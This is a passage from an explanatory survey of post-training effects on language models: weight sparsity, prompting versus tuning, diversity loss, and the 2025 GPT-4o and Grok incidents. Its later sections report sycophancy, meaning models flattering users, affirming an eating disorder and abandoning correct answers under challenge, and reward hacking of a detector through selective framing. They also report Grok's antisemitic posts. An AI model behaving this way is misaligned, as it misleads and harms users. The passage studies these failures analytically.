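| SFT | about 90% | about 7% |
| DPO | about 81% | about 7% |

A KL penalty made almost no difference to how many weights changed. A model trained with one kept 69.8% of its weights unchanged, compared with 68.8% for a model trained without one.

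Later work showed that many of the "unchanged" weights had received small updates that rounding hid. Most models store and use their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's value is lost to rounding. At each step of their reinforcement learning runs, about 99% of the weights received an update, but about 99% of the stored values stayed the same. The training software also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small updates can add up over time. For a weight of 0.02 and a typical update of 0.000003, it would take about 26 updates in the same direction to change the bfloat16 value.

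Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a more careful test for changes in bfloat16 and found that training had left 36–92% of the weights unchanged in newer reasoning models. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They don't think rounding is the whole explanation, because separate training runs from the same starting model tended to change the same weights. In one layer, the overlap between runs was around 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance.

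Researchers also disagree about where the changes occur. Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread evenly over nearly all layers, while *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most were in the middle layers. The three later papers all covered training with verifiable rewards, so they don't show how RLHF itself would compare.

### Small changes inside, large changes outside

These counts don't directly measure how much behaviour changes. If DPO changes 19% of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter model, it still changes about 1.5 billion numbers, and the network uses them for every token it reads or writes. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that these scattered changes could affect activations in almost every possible direction. This can be compatible with the single shared direction in *D-STEER*, because an update that can shift activations in many directions may still shift them mostly in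 one on the prompts people use.

Changing many of a model's weights doesn't guarantee a large effect either. If the usual pattern held, SFT probably altered far more of InstructGPT's weights than RLHF did, but RLHF improved its truthfulness much more.

How deeply training changes a network may matter more for whether the change lasts. If old tendencies survive inside the network, unusual inputs or further training might bring them back more easily than if training had removed them. Tam worries that ordinary use could do this too, because a model that picks up a user's politics over a long conversation might gradually drift towards partisan answers. Tam's 84 prompts were single sentence openings, so they can't show whether this happens. A direct test would track both the partisan scores and the text through long conversations with users of known political views.

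## Reproducing a tuned model with a prompt or a few examples

If tuning leaves most of a base model's knowledge in place, a developer might get similar answers with very little or no tuning. This is plausible under the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost wholly from pretraining, and that post-training mainly selects a style and format. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the hypothesis and tested it by tuning a model on 1,000 examples. Later that year, another group used only a prompt. Both approaches worked surprisingly well, but later tests found that prompted base models usually fall short of tuned ones, especially after the first exchange of a conversation.

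### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that a model that only has to learn a style should need few examples. They used SFT to train Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, totaling about 750,000 tokens. Of these examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories. The researchers wrote 200 more in a uniform, helpful tone and took 50 from a public collection of language tasks.

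Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 Alpaca examples.

The DaVinci003 result doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because LIMA and DaVinci003 had different base models. Only the Alpaca comparison kept the base model fixed, and it compared two sets of demonstrations. Human preferences also influenced LIMA, because Zhou and colleagues chose highly rated Stack Exchange answers for its data and picked the final copy of the model by hand after looking at its answers to 50 prompts. LIMA is therefore good evidence that a pleasing chatbot doesn't require reinforcement learning, but not that it can do without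 human judgments.

LIMA was also less dependable than a commercial product, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledged. It gave safe answers to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

### URIAL and the tokens that change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined the hypothesis one token at a time. They had a tuned model write an answer, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. With Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%.

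The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or words that begin a refusal or warning. The two models usually agreed on the tokens that carried facts, and they differed most at the start of an answer. Two other models, tuned with SFT alone, showed much the same pattern as Llama 2 Chat, which was tuned with both SFT and RLHF, so the pattern is not specific to human feedback.

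The agreement is high partly because the base model was always given the tuned model's words to continue, so the test doesn't show that the base model would have started a good answer itself. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% of positions is about 16 tokens, and a single one of them, such as the first word of a refusal, can change the rest of the answer.

Lin and colleagues then wrote URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt with general instructions and three sample exchanges. The sample answers typically open warmly, list numbered points and end with a summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, depth and safety. The base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt, compared with 4.44 for the official tuned version. For Llama 2 70B, the averages were 4.74 and 4.67. Llama 2 7B scored 2.90 with a bare question template, 4.33 with URIAL and 4.47 after tuning.

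However, URIAL's prompt borrowed from tuned models. Lin and colleagues modelled its sample answers on the style of ChatGPT and similar assistants, and adapted its instructions from Llama 2 Chat's system prompt. URIAL shows that a page of text can convey a popular style once developers know what that style is, but human feedback may still have been necessary to find it.

### Prompting against tuning on newer models

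Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more models. They used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores the answers to a question and a follow-up out of 10:

| Model | First answer, base with URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, base with URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
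| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first answers, the prompted base model outscored the tuned model only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had already tested. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the prompted score hardly changed, while the tuned score rose by 1.6 points. Meta's post-training may have improved, or the newer base model may have gained abilities that this prompt doesn't bring out. OpenAI's raters had also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 given a few-shot prompt.

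Better prompts narrowed the gap but did not close it. URIAL's examples are single exchanges, and extending them to two exchanges raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on follow-up answers from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version. Adding random high-quality examples stopped helping after about 10–30 examples. Searching for the best examples to add raised the same model's score on first answers to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned version.

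Some of URIAL's success came from Lin and colleagues' choice to always take the most probable token and penalize repetition. With those settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. More random sampling could make the base model perform much worse, while the tuned version did about equally well across all the settings.

Zhao and colleagues also compared using the same examples as a prompt and as SFT data. For Mistral, the two methods gave first answers of nearly equal quality up to about 50 examples, after which only SFT kept improving. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed at least 2,000 to catch up. SFT gave better follow-ups for both models, even though every example was a single exchange. Adding more of those examples to the prompt made follow-ups worse.

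### Why tuned answers vary less

When a tuned model answers the same question five times, its answers are usually more alike than a base model's. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) measured this similarity in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* as the share of word stems two answers have in common. On open-ended questions, such as who was the greatest woman in history, the average was 0.11 for base Llama 2 7B and 0.34 for its chat version.

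Lake and colleagues attribute most of the chat model's loss of variety to two changes. It stopped producing irrelevant text, such as a block of data where an answer should be, and it combined material that the base model had spread over several answers. On controversial questions, the base model's answers averaged 37 words and usually took one side, while the chat model's averaged 412 words and usually presented both. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism (variety across answers) to Overton pluralism (covering the range of reasonable views within one answer). When a base answer contained information that the chat answer lacked, GPT-4 tended to rate the base answer unhelpful.

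Removing bad answers can't explain all the narrowing in newer models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) generated 16 answers per prompt from 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. For tasks with checkable answers, they repeated the measurement on the correct answers alone. About 83% of the loss in diversity remained on a test of following exact instructions, and 38% on a programming test. In story writing, the 16 samples amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories before tuning and 2.6 after, although an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time.

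The stage at which diversity fell depended on the training data. The table shows changes in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Only two models wrote the SFT answers for Think, while Instruct's came from more sources. Instruct started from Think's SFT model, so its own SFT must have restored some variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that SFT can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and data. None of these Olmo models were trained with RLHF, since their reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards.

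### Raters who favour familiar text

Human preferences could narrow a model's answers in another way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters systematically favour familiar text. They call this typicality bias and report finding it in preference datasets. More data would not help, because even a perfect reward model would learn the bias.

The formula for the ideal policy shows how much a slight bias could matter. Suppose an answer's reward is its quality q plus a bonus for familiarity, α log π_ref. Substituting this into the formula gives

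π_opt ∝ π_ref^(1 + α/β) exp(q/β).

If the reference model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and α is 0.2, raters will pick the more familiar answer only 52% of the time. But with β = 0.1 the exponent is 3, and the policy will give that answer 77% of the time, instead of the 60% it would give if raters had no bias.

Replacing people with AI graders may not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which AI judges preferred text they could easily predict, whoever had written it. In the paper's own experiments, post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely changed which text they preferred as judges.

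To restore variety, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several answers along with their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this works about as well as asking for all the answers at once, and sometimes worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 87% of the possibilities when asked for probabilities and 93% when not. So some of the variety survives tuning and a prompt can bring it out, as the Meta team had found with requests for diverse values. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't restore the lost variety on their own, but they tested removing the model's written reasoning, not asking for a list.

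The narrowing matters to researchers who use models to simulate people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), base models matched human behaviour better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, but it grew over successive generations of Qwen.

### Do hints about content beg the question?

Lake and colleagues also tried to make base models imitate tuned ones. They gave the base model progressively more help, starting with URIAL and then using the tuned model's answers to other questions as examples. The strongest prompts added GPT-4's summary of the tuned model's answer to the question being asked.

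With the hint, the closest of five base-model answers to an open-ended question had a word overlap of 0.33 with the tuned model's answer, compared with an average of 0.34 between two tuned answers to the same question. On controversial questions, the overlap was 0.31 between the closest base answer and the tuned answer, and 0.36 between two tuned answers. Lake and colleagues concluded that tuning captures the useful, assistant-like part of a base model's behaviour but does not extend it.

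The hint makes the comparison partly circular. If tuning changed which women the model names as the greatest in history, a summary that lists them gives the base model that part of tuning's effect. The comparison also favors the base model because it sets the best of five base answers against an average pair of tuned ones. Prompts without the hint brought the models closer together, but by less.

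The experiment is better evidence about the base model's knowledge than about which answers it would give without the summary. A summary leaves out most of an answer's details, so the base model had to supply them, and it evidently could once the prompt specified what to cover. But RLHF largely changes which of its possible answers a model gives, and in this test the prompt already determined much of that.

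### What more examples add

LIMA's tests of style and helpfulness suggested that more data brought little benefit. In a side experiment with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, a 16-fold increase in examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured correct answers instead. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Performance P rose with the number of examples D as a power law:

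P ∝ D^(1/b).

If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.8. No score can exceed 100%, so the law can hold only over a limited range.

An analysis of errors on mathematics and multi-step questions helps reconcile the two results. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes continued to fall with more examples.

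The choice of judge also matters. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of test problems right and the other got 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's comparison prompt, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the other's 0.24%. A preference test can therefore make a superficial change look sufficient even when most of the answers are wrong.

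They also tested whether tuning helps a model use new knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and wrote direct and multi-step questions about them. For example, they asked which artist had Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023 (Miley Cyrus) and, as the harder version, who that artist's father was. With the relevant event in the prompt, the base model got 34% of the harder questions right. A copy that had first been tuned to answer multi-step questions, on data containing none of these events, got 71%. When the researchers trained both models on the events instead of putting them in the prompt, the scores were 37% and 55%.

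The gain was probably not all in reasoning. Even when given the event, the base model answered only 49% of the direct questions correctly, compared with 86% for the tuned copy, so much of its difficulty may have been with answering questions at all. These experiments used only SFT, so they don't show how performance would scale with human comparisons.

### How much fits in the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part directly. They left every other layer of a base model alone and trained only its output layer, which turns the final activations into token scores, to imitate the tuned model. They counted whatever this could reproduce as superficial. For Llama 2, they compared the result with full tuning, URIAL and SFT on LIMA's examples:

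| Test and model size | Base | URIAL | LIMA's examples | New output layer | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 3.7% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Mathematics, 13B | 6.6% | 17.7% | 11.4% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 41% | 42% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23% | 50% | 51% | 55% | 71% |

On average, the new output layer recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. It recovered all of the improvement on tests of toxic and harmful answers, whereas LIMA's examples left those scores about the same or worse. Full tuning here included both SFT and RLHF, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

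For example, when totalling a bakery bill, the model with the new output layer set out its working much as the tuned model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The tuned model got the right total, $694.

Tuning can also change a model much earlier in the network without changing what the model knows. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their tuned versions. Linear probes on a model's activations could usually distinguish German texts written by people from those written by AI, but the models' own answers were poor, and tuning made them worse on average. When the task was to judge whether negated statements were true, tuning corrected answers that several base models had got wrong despite representing the truth clearly. In two models with a saved copy from each training stage, the change in how they judged authorship came during SFT and depended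 on weights in the early layers. Training can thus make a model's judgments considerably better or worse by mainly changing how it uses what it represents.

### The length of the shortest program

Part of the disagreement comes from words such as "knowledge" and "superficial", which LIMA did not define precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. For a task T, a required score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

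C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of added weights. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when it can use a pretrained model.

No procedure can compute the exact length of the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short programs that worked. With a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, the base version of Olmo 3 32B scored 72.2% on grade-school mathematics. None of the base models they tested scored above 29.6% without a program. A 151-kilobyte program raised the 32B model's score to 78.4%.

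The new definition makes both sides' evidence comparable. LIMA and URIAL found short programs that score fairly well. Raghavendra and colleagues showed that a higher score takes more information, which the definition allows. Chen and colleagues' output layer is an inefficient program, since others are both shorter and more accurate, so its failures don't show that a task requires deep changes.

Post-training shortened the programs. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best mathematics score, but after post-training, making programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to the score. Post-training also raised the best score of another model, SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8%. The developers of both models included training data for this test in post-training, which may explain part of the effect.

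The new definition is easier to test but weaker than the original. It doesn't specify how short the program must be or how good its score, and it doesn't count the effort of finding the program. A small amount of information can also have a large effect. A ranking of nine answers carries at most log₂(9!) bits, or about 18.5, so the rankings OpenAI collected on 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT carried at most about 76 kilobytes, not counting the prompts and answers. Yet the resulting model was far more popular than the one OpenAI started with.

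### What a prompt doesn't reproduce

Lake and colleagues argue that if a prompt can consistently evoke an ability, the ability was already in the model. That is reasonable, but training may still have had a large effect, because it can change how often the ability appears. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, every version of Olmo 3 solved 94–97% of grade-school mathematics problems at least once in 16 attempts. On a single attempt, the base model solved 56% and the Think version 93%. If a task required ten such steps, and each succeeded independently, the base model would finish it 0.3% of the time and the Think version 48%.

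Prompting also moves computation from training to use. LIMA's training run made 15 passes over 750,000 tokens, or about 11 million tokens. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so on a model of the same size, processing URIAL's prompt would take as much computation as LIMA's training after about 33,000 requests. Lin and colleagues point out that developers can avoid most of this computation by processing the fixed prompt once and storing the result, though the prompt still takes up part of the context window in every conversation. They also expect tuning to remain necessary for some work in coding, mathematics and agents.

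The difference is clearest when a conversation continues. LIMA at first failed within three exchanges in six of ten test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues retrained it with 30 sample conversations added, it failed on one reply out of 46, down from 15 out of 42. They saw this as support for their hypothesis, since 30 examples could hardly have taught the skill from nothing. Putting two-exchange examples in a prompt also helped Llama 3.1 8B, but its second answers on MT-Bench still scored about a point below the tuned version's. MT-Bench ends after the second answer, so it doesn't test whether the gap widens in longer conversations.

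## GPT-4o and Grok in 2025: a changed reward and a changed system prompt

Developers usually combine tuning with a system prompt. In 2025 two companies each changed one of these in a live product and later had to explain the result in public. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with training that drew partly on users' ratings, and ChatGPT began to flatter people. In July, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accidentally gave its chatbot Grok some extra instructions, and Grok praised Hitler on the social network X.

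### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a Bloomberg report in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations, and it replied with lines celebrating hunger. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or unwise.

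By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a quick fix, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured it. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, which was weak evidence. The trial's metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up will do well on such a trial whether or not its advice is good.

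### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with SFT and then with reinforcement learning, using several rewards at once. These measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included newer data and changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user).

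This differs from RLHF in the strict sense, because a thumbs-up rates one answer instead of comparing two. OpenAI did not say how it turned the ratings into a reward. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the ratings.

OpenAI could know what the update contained and what its tests had missed, but it was less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might together have made the model sycophantic. It believed these changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. Three days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account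 compares the model with one trained without the new reward, which would be the most direct test of that reward's effect.

A simple calculation shows how a weaker main reward could have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the main reward makes up 80% of the total, the frank answer leads by 0.5. If each makes up half, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, this change in weights would move the ideal policy from giving the frank answer 99% of the time to giving the flattering one 92% of the time, even though both sets of scores stayed the same.

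OpenAI confirmed that the line "try to match the user's vibe" in the system prompt did not cause GPT-4o's sycophancy, and other observers reported that the line had been there for much longer. The prompt had at first seemed a possible cause, and an OpenAI employee said that the launch version had had unintended effects. Willison (2025), a blog post, compares the leaked prompts from before and after the Sunday repair. The "vibe" line appears in the old prompt, and the new one includes an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

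### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Human feedback can produce sycophancy even when every part of training works as designed. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that this held even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

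A small bias in raters' labels can make a model's behaviour much more biased, as with the comforting answers in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration. If the reference model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one 55% of the time, the ideal policy with β = 0.1 will agree 65% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when this kind of amplification occurs. Let p be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with the false belief. Let M_agree be the average of exp(r/β) over those answers, M_correct the average over the answers that correct the user, and Z the average over all of them. RLHF's ideal policy changes the share that agree by

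Δp = p(1 − p)(M_agree − M_correct) / Z.

Sycophancy rises whenever M_agree is larger than M_correct. Because of the exponential, a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh many poor ones. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.3. If the reference model agrees half the time, light optimization against this reward model (β = 2) lowers the share of agreeing answers to 45%, but heavy optimization against the same reward model (β = 0.5) raises it to 85%.

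Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user, using factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that did not, then scored them all with open reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of drafts increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT counterpart. But the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, so RLHF's overall effect depends on what users ask and how strongly the policy is optimized for reward.

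Sycophancy may also depend on who does the rating, though this is still a conjecture. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues suggest this is because someone who holds a mistaken belief may prefer the answer that repeats it. ChatGPT users who click the rating buttons are judging replies to their own messages, whereas InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's prompts.

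Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty to subtract from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising is β log(M_agree / M_correct), or about 0.86 points in the example with β = 0.5. To apply it, a developer must reliably detect such agreement during training. Otherwise, the policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a false claim through selective framing.

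### Sycophancy that came before preference training

Models can be sycophantic without any training on preferences. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. After SFT, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The preference training was DPO or a variant, so the study doesn't cover RLHF in the strict sense.

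Human preferences could still have contributed indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other language models wrote much of the SFT data, and that those models had been through preference training.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found a much larger rise during Olmo 3's DPO stage. When the user challenged a correct answer to a factual question, the model gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Training only on the pairs that paired a large Qwen model's answer with a small one's gave a rate of 35%. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels gave a rate of 0.6%.

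Hardly any of the training conversations resembled the test. A search found only 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and the model never gave in to the user in those. But the large Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one, and Olmo seems to have learned the difference from answers on unrelated subjects, without needing human raters who liked flattery.

Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised Olmo 3's score by only 3.3 points on their own test of yielding to challenges. The challenges in that test escalated until the user cited evidence for the wrong answer, and the SFT model already gave in about 60% of the time. DPO therefore had less room to raise the score, which may explain part of the gap.

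Some of the wider disagreement comes from using "sycophancy" for two behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deferring to a claim in the prompt from abandoning an answer already given. All the base models it tested deferred to claims in the prompt, and they gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, while post-trained models were more likely to abandon them. In Tülu 3, this tendency was strongest after SFT, and DPO then reduced it. In Olmo 2, it grew at every stage.

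Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved copies of 30 models and found that both behaviours usually appeared before post-training. In Olmo 3 they rose sharply during midtraining, when Ai2 introduced data containing instructions. Post-training then increased or decreased them. Huang and Cai used moral questions and wrote the model's first answer themselves, so their base models were not challenged on answers they had generated. This could be why these models gave in more readily than the base models that Yao and colleagues tested.

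The earlier GPT-4o had also been through pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning, and may already have been somewhat sycophantic. Those stages can explain its starting level of sycophancy but not a sudden rise between two versions. The rise must have come from something OpenAI changed in April, which could include the newer data as well as the reward.

### Grok's sixteen hours

xAI publishes some of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. On Sunday, July 6, 2025, it added several lines, as *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reported that week. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Another told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. Fortune (2025) described the new prompt as more aggressive than the previous one. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and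 called itself "MechaHitler". Reporters naturally connected the two events, among them Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*.

xAI's own explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, pointed to different instructions. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a change to the code that supplied the X chatbot with its instructions had added an outdated set to them. They stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot. After experiments to isolate the cause, xAI blamed three of the lines. One said that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, one told it to reflect the tone and context of the post, and one told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, Grok therefore tended to produce more of it. xAI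 removed the outdated code and reorganized the system around it.

xAI attributed the change to the prompt and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Musk's comments were less consistent. He first said that Grok had been too compliant with users. A few days later, in a post that Maginative reproduces, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The prompt and foundation-model explanations are compatible, because a prompt can bring out material that a model learned in pretraining.

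Outsiders could verify only part of xAI's account, because they could not see the outdated instructions while they were active or repeat xAI's experiments on the same system. They could read the posts and see the edits on GitHub, where xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday night, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The Decoder also reported that xAI later revised the prompt to allow politically incorrect claims again if they had empirical support. That decision fits xAI's account, since the company evidently did not think that the public line had caused the posts.

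In a more systematic test, the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface, using the published system prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By July 11, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a passage FlowingData (2025) quotes. A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these prompts, gave more neutral answers.

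If the interface served the same model each time, this test was a controlled comparison, and OpenAI published nothing like it for GPT-4o. Many answers moved in the direction Musk did not want, which also shows how imprecise a prompt can be. But the test measured political slant under ordinary prompts, so it doesn't confirm that the three outdated lines caused the posts about Hitler.

### How the two failures differed

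| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok on X, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Clear within days of release, after training of unknown length | Within hours of the code change |
| Breadth | ChatGPT's default manner with any user | Replies on X, and no other service according to xAI |
| What outsiders could see | Answers and leaked system prompts, but not the rewards | Public posts and published prompts, but not the added lines |
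| Reversal | A partial repair by prompt, then a 24-hour return to the old model | Disabling the bot and deleting the lines |
| Traces in the weights | In the withdrawn version | None, if xAI's account is right |

OpenAI could reverse its update quickly only because it had kept the previous weights, and reverting also lost whatever the update had improved. OpenAI said its Sunday change to the system prompt had mitigated much of the harm, but it replaced the model anyway. The prompt could restrain a trained habit without removing it, as could the later instruction against goblins in Codex.

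The flattery was also harder for outsiders to recognize than the problem with Grok, whose posts anyone on X could read and share. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but each saw only their own conversations, and a user who was complimented might not realize that anything was wrong.

Deleting Grok's instructions did not undo all their effects. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from xAI about a newer model, Grok 4, which had no surname. When someone asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". xAI responded by changing the prompt again. The old posts had affected Grok 4 without changing its weights, and they could also end up in the training data of future models.

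### Does a prompt owe its power to post-training?

Grok's instructions may have had such an effect partly because post-training had taught it to follow instructions. OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT lend this some support. Changing the instruction from being respectful to being as offensive as possible raised InstructGPT's toxicity score about four times as much as it raised GPT-3's. This difference can't be attributed to RLHF alone, because InstructGPT's training also included SFT. But base models also respond to prompts, as the experiments with URIAL showed, and those that Yao and colleagues tested already weighed a claim by its source.

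Post-training still can't explain why Grok's behavior changed on July 8 and not a week earlier. If xAI's account is right, the model was the same before and after, and only its instructions differed. Training made a large effect possible, but the lines added to the system prompt determined its timing and form.

The objection is more persuasive as a point about blame. Goedecke suggests that post-training begins selecting a character and the system prompt finishes selecting it. If Grok's training had left no hateful personality for a prompt to bring out, the three lines might only have made it rude. A developer could therefore have prevented the posts by changing either the prompt or the training.

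This also means we can't always divide a model's behaviour into a share due to tuning and a share due to the prompt. Compared with GPT-3 given the respectful instruction, tuning alone lowered the toxicity score by 0.037, and the offensive instruction alone raised it by 0.052. If these effects added up, applying both would have raised the score by 0.015. It actually rose by 0.167, mostly because the tuning and the instruction interacted.

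## Pretraining data and network design: shaping a model before feedback
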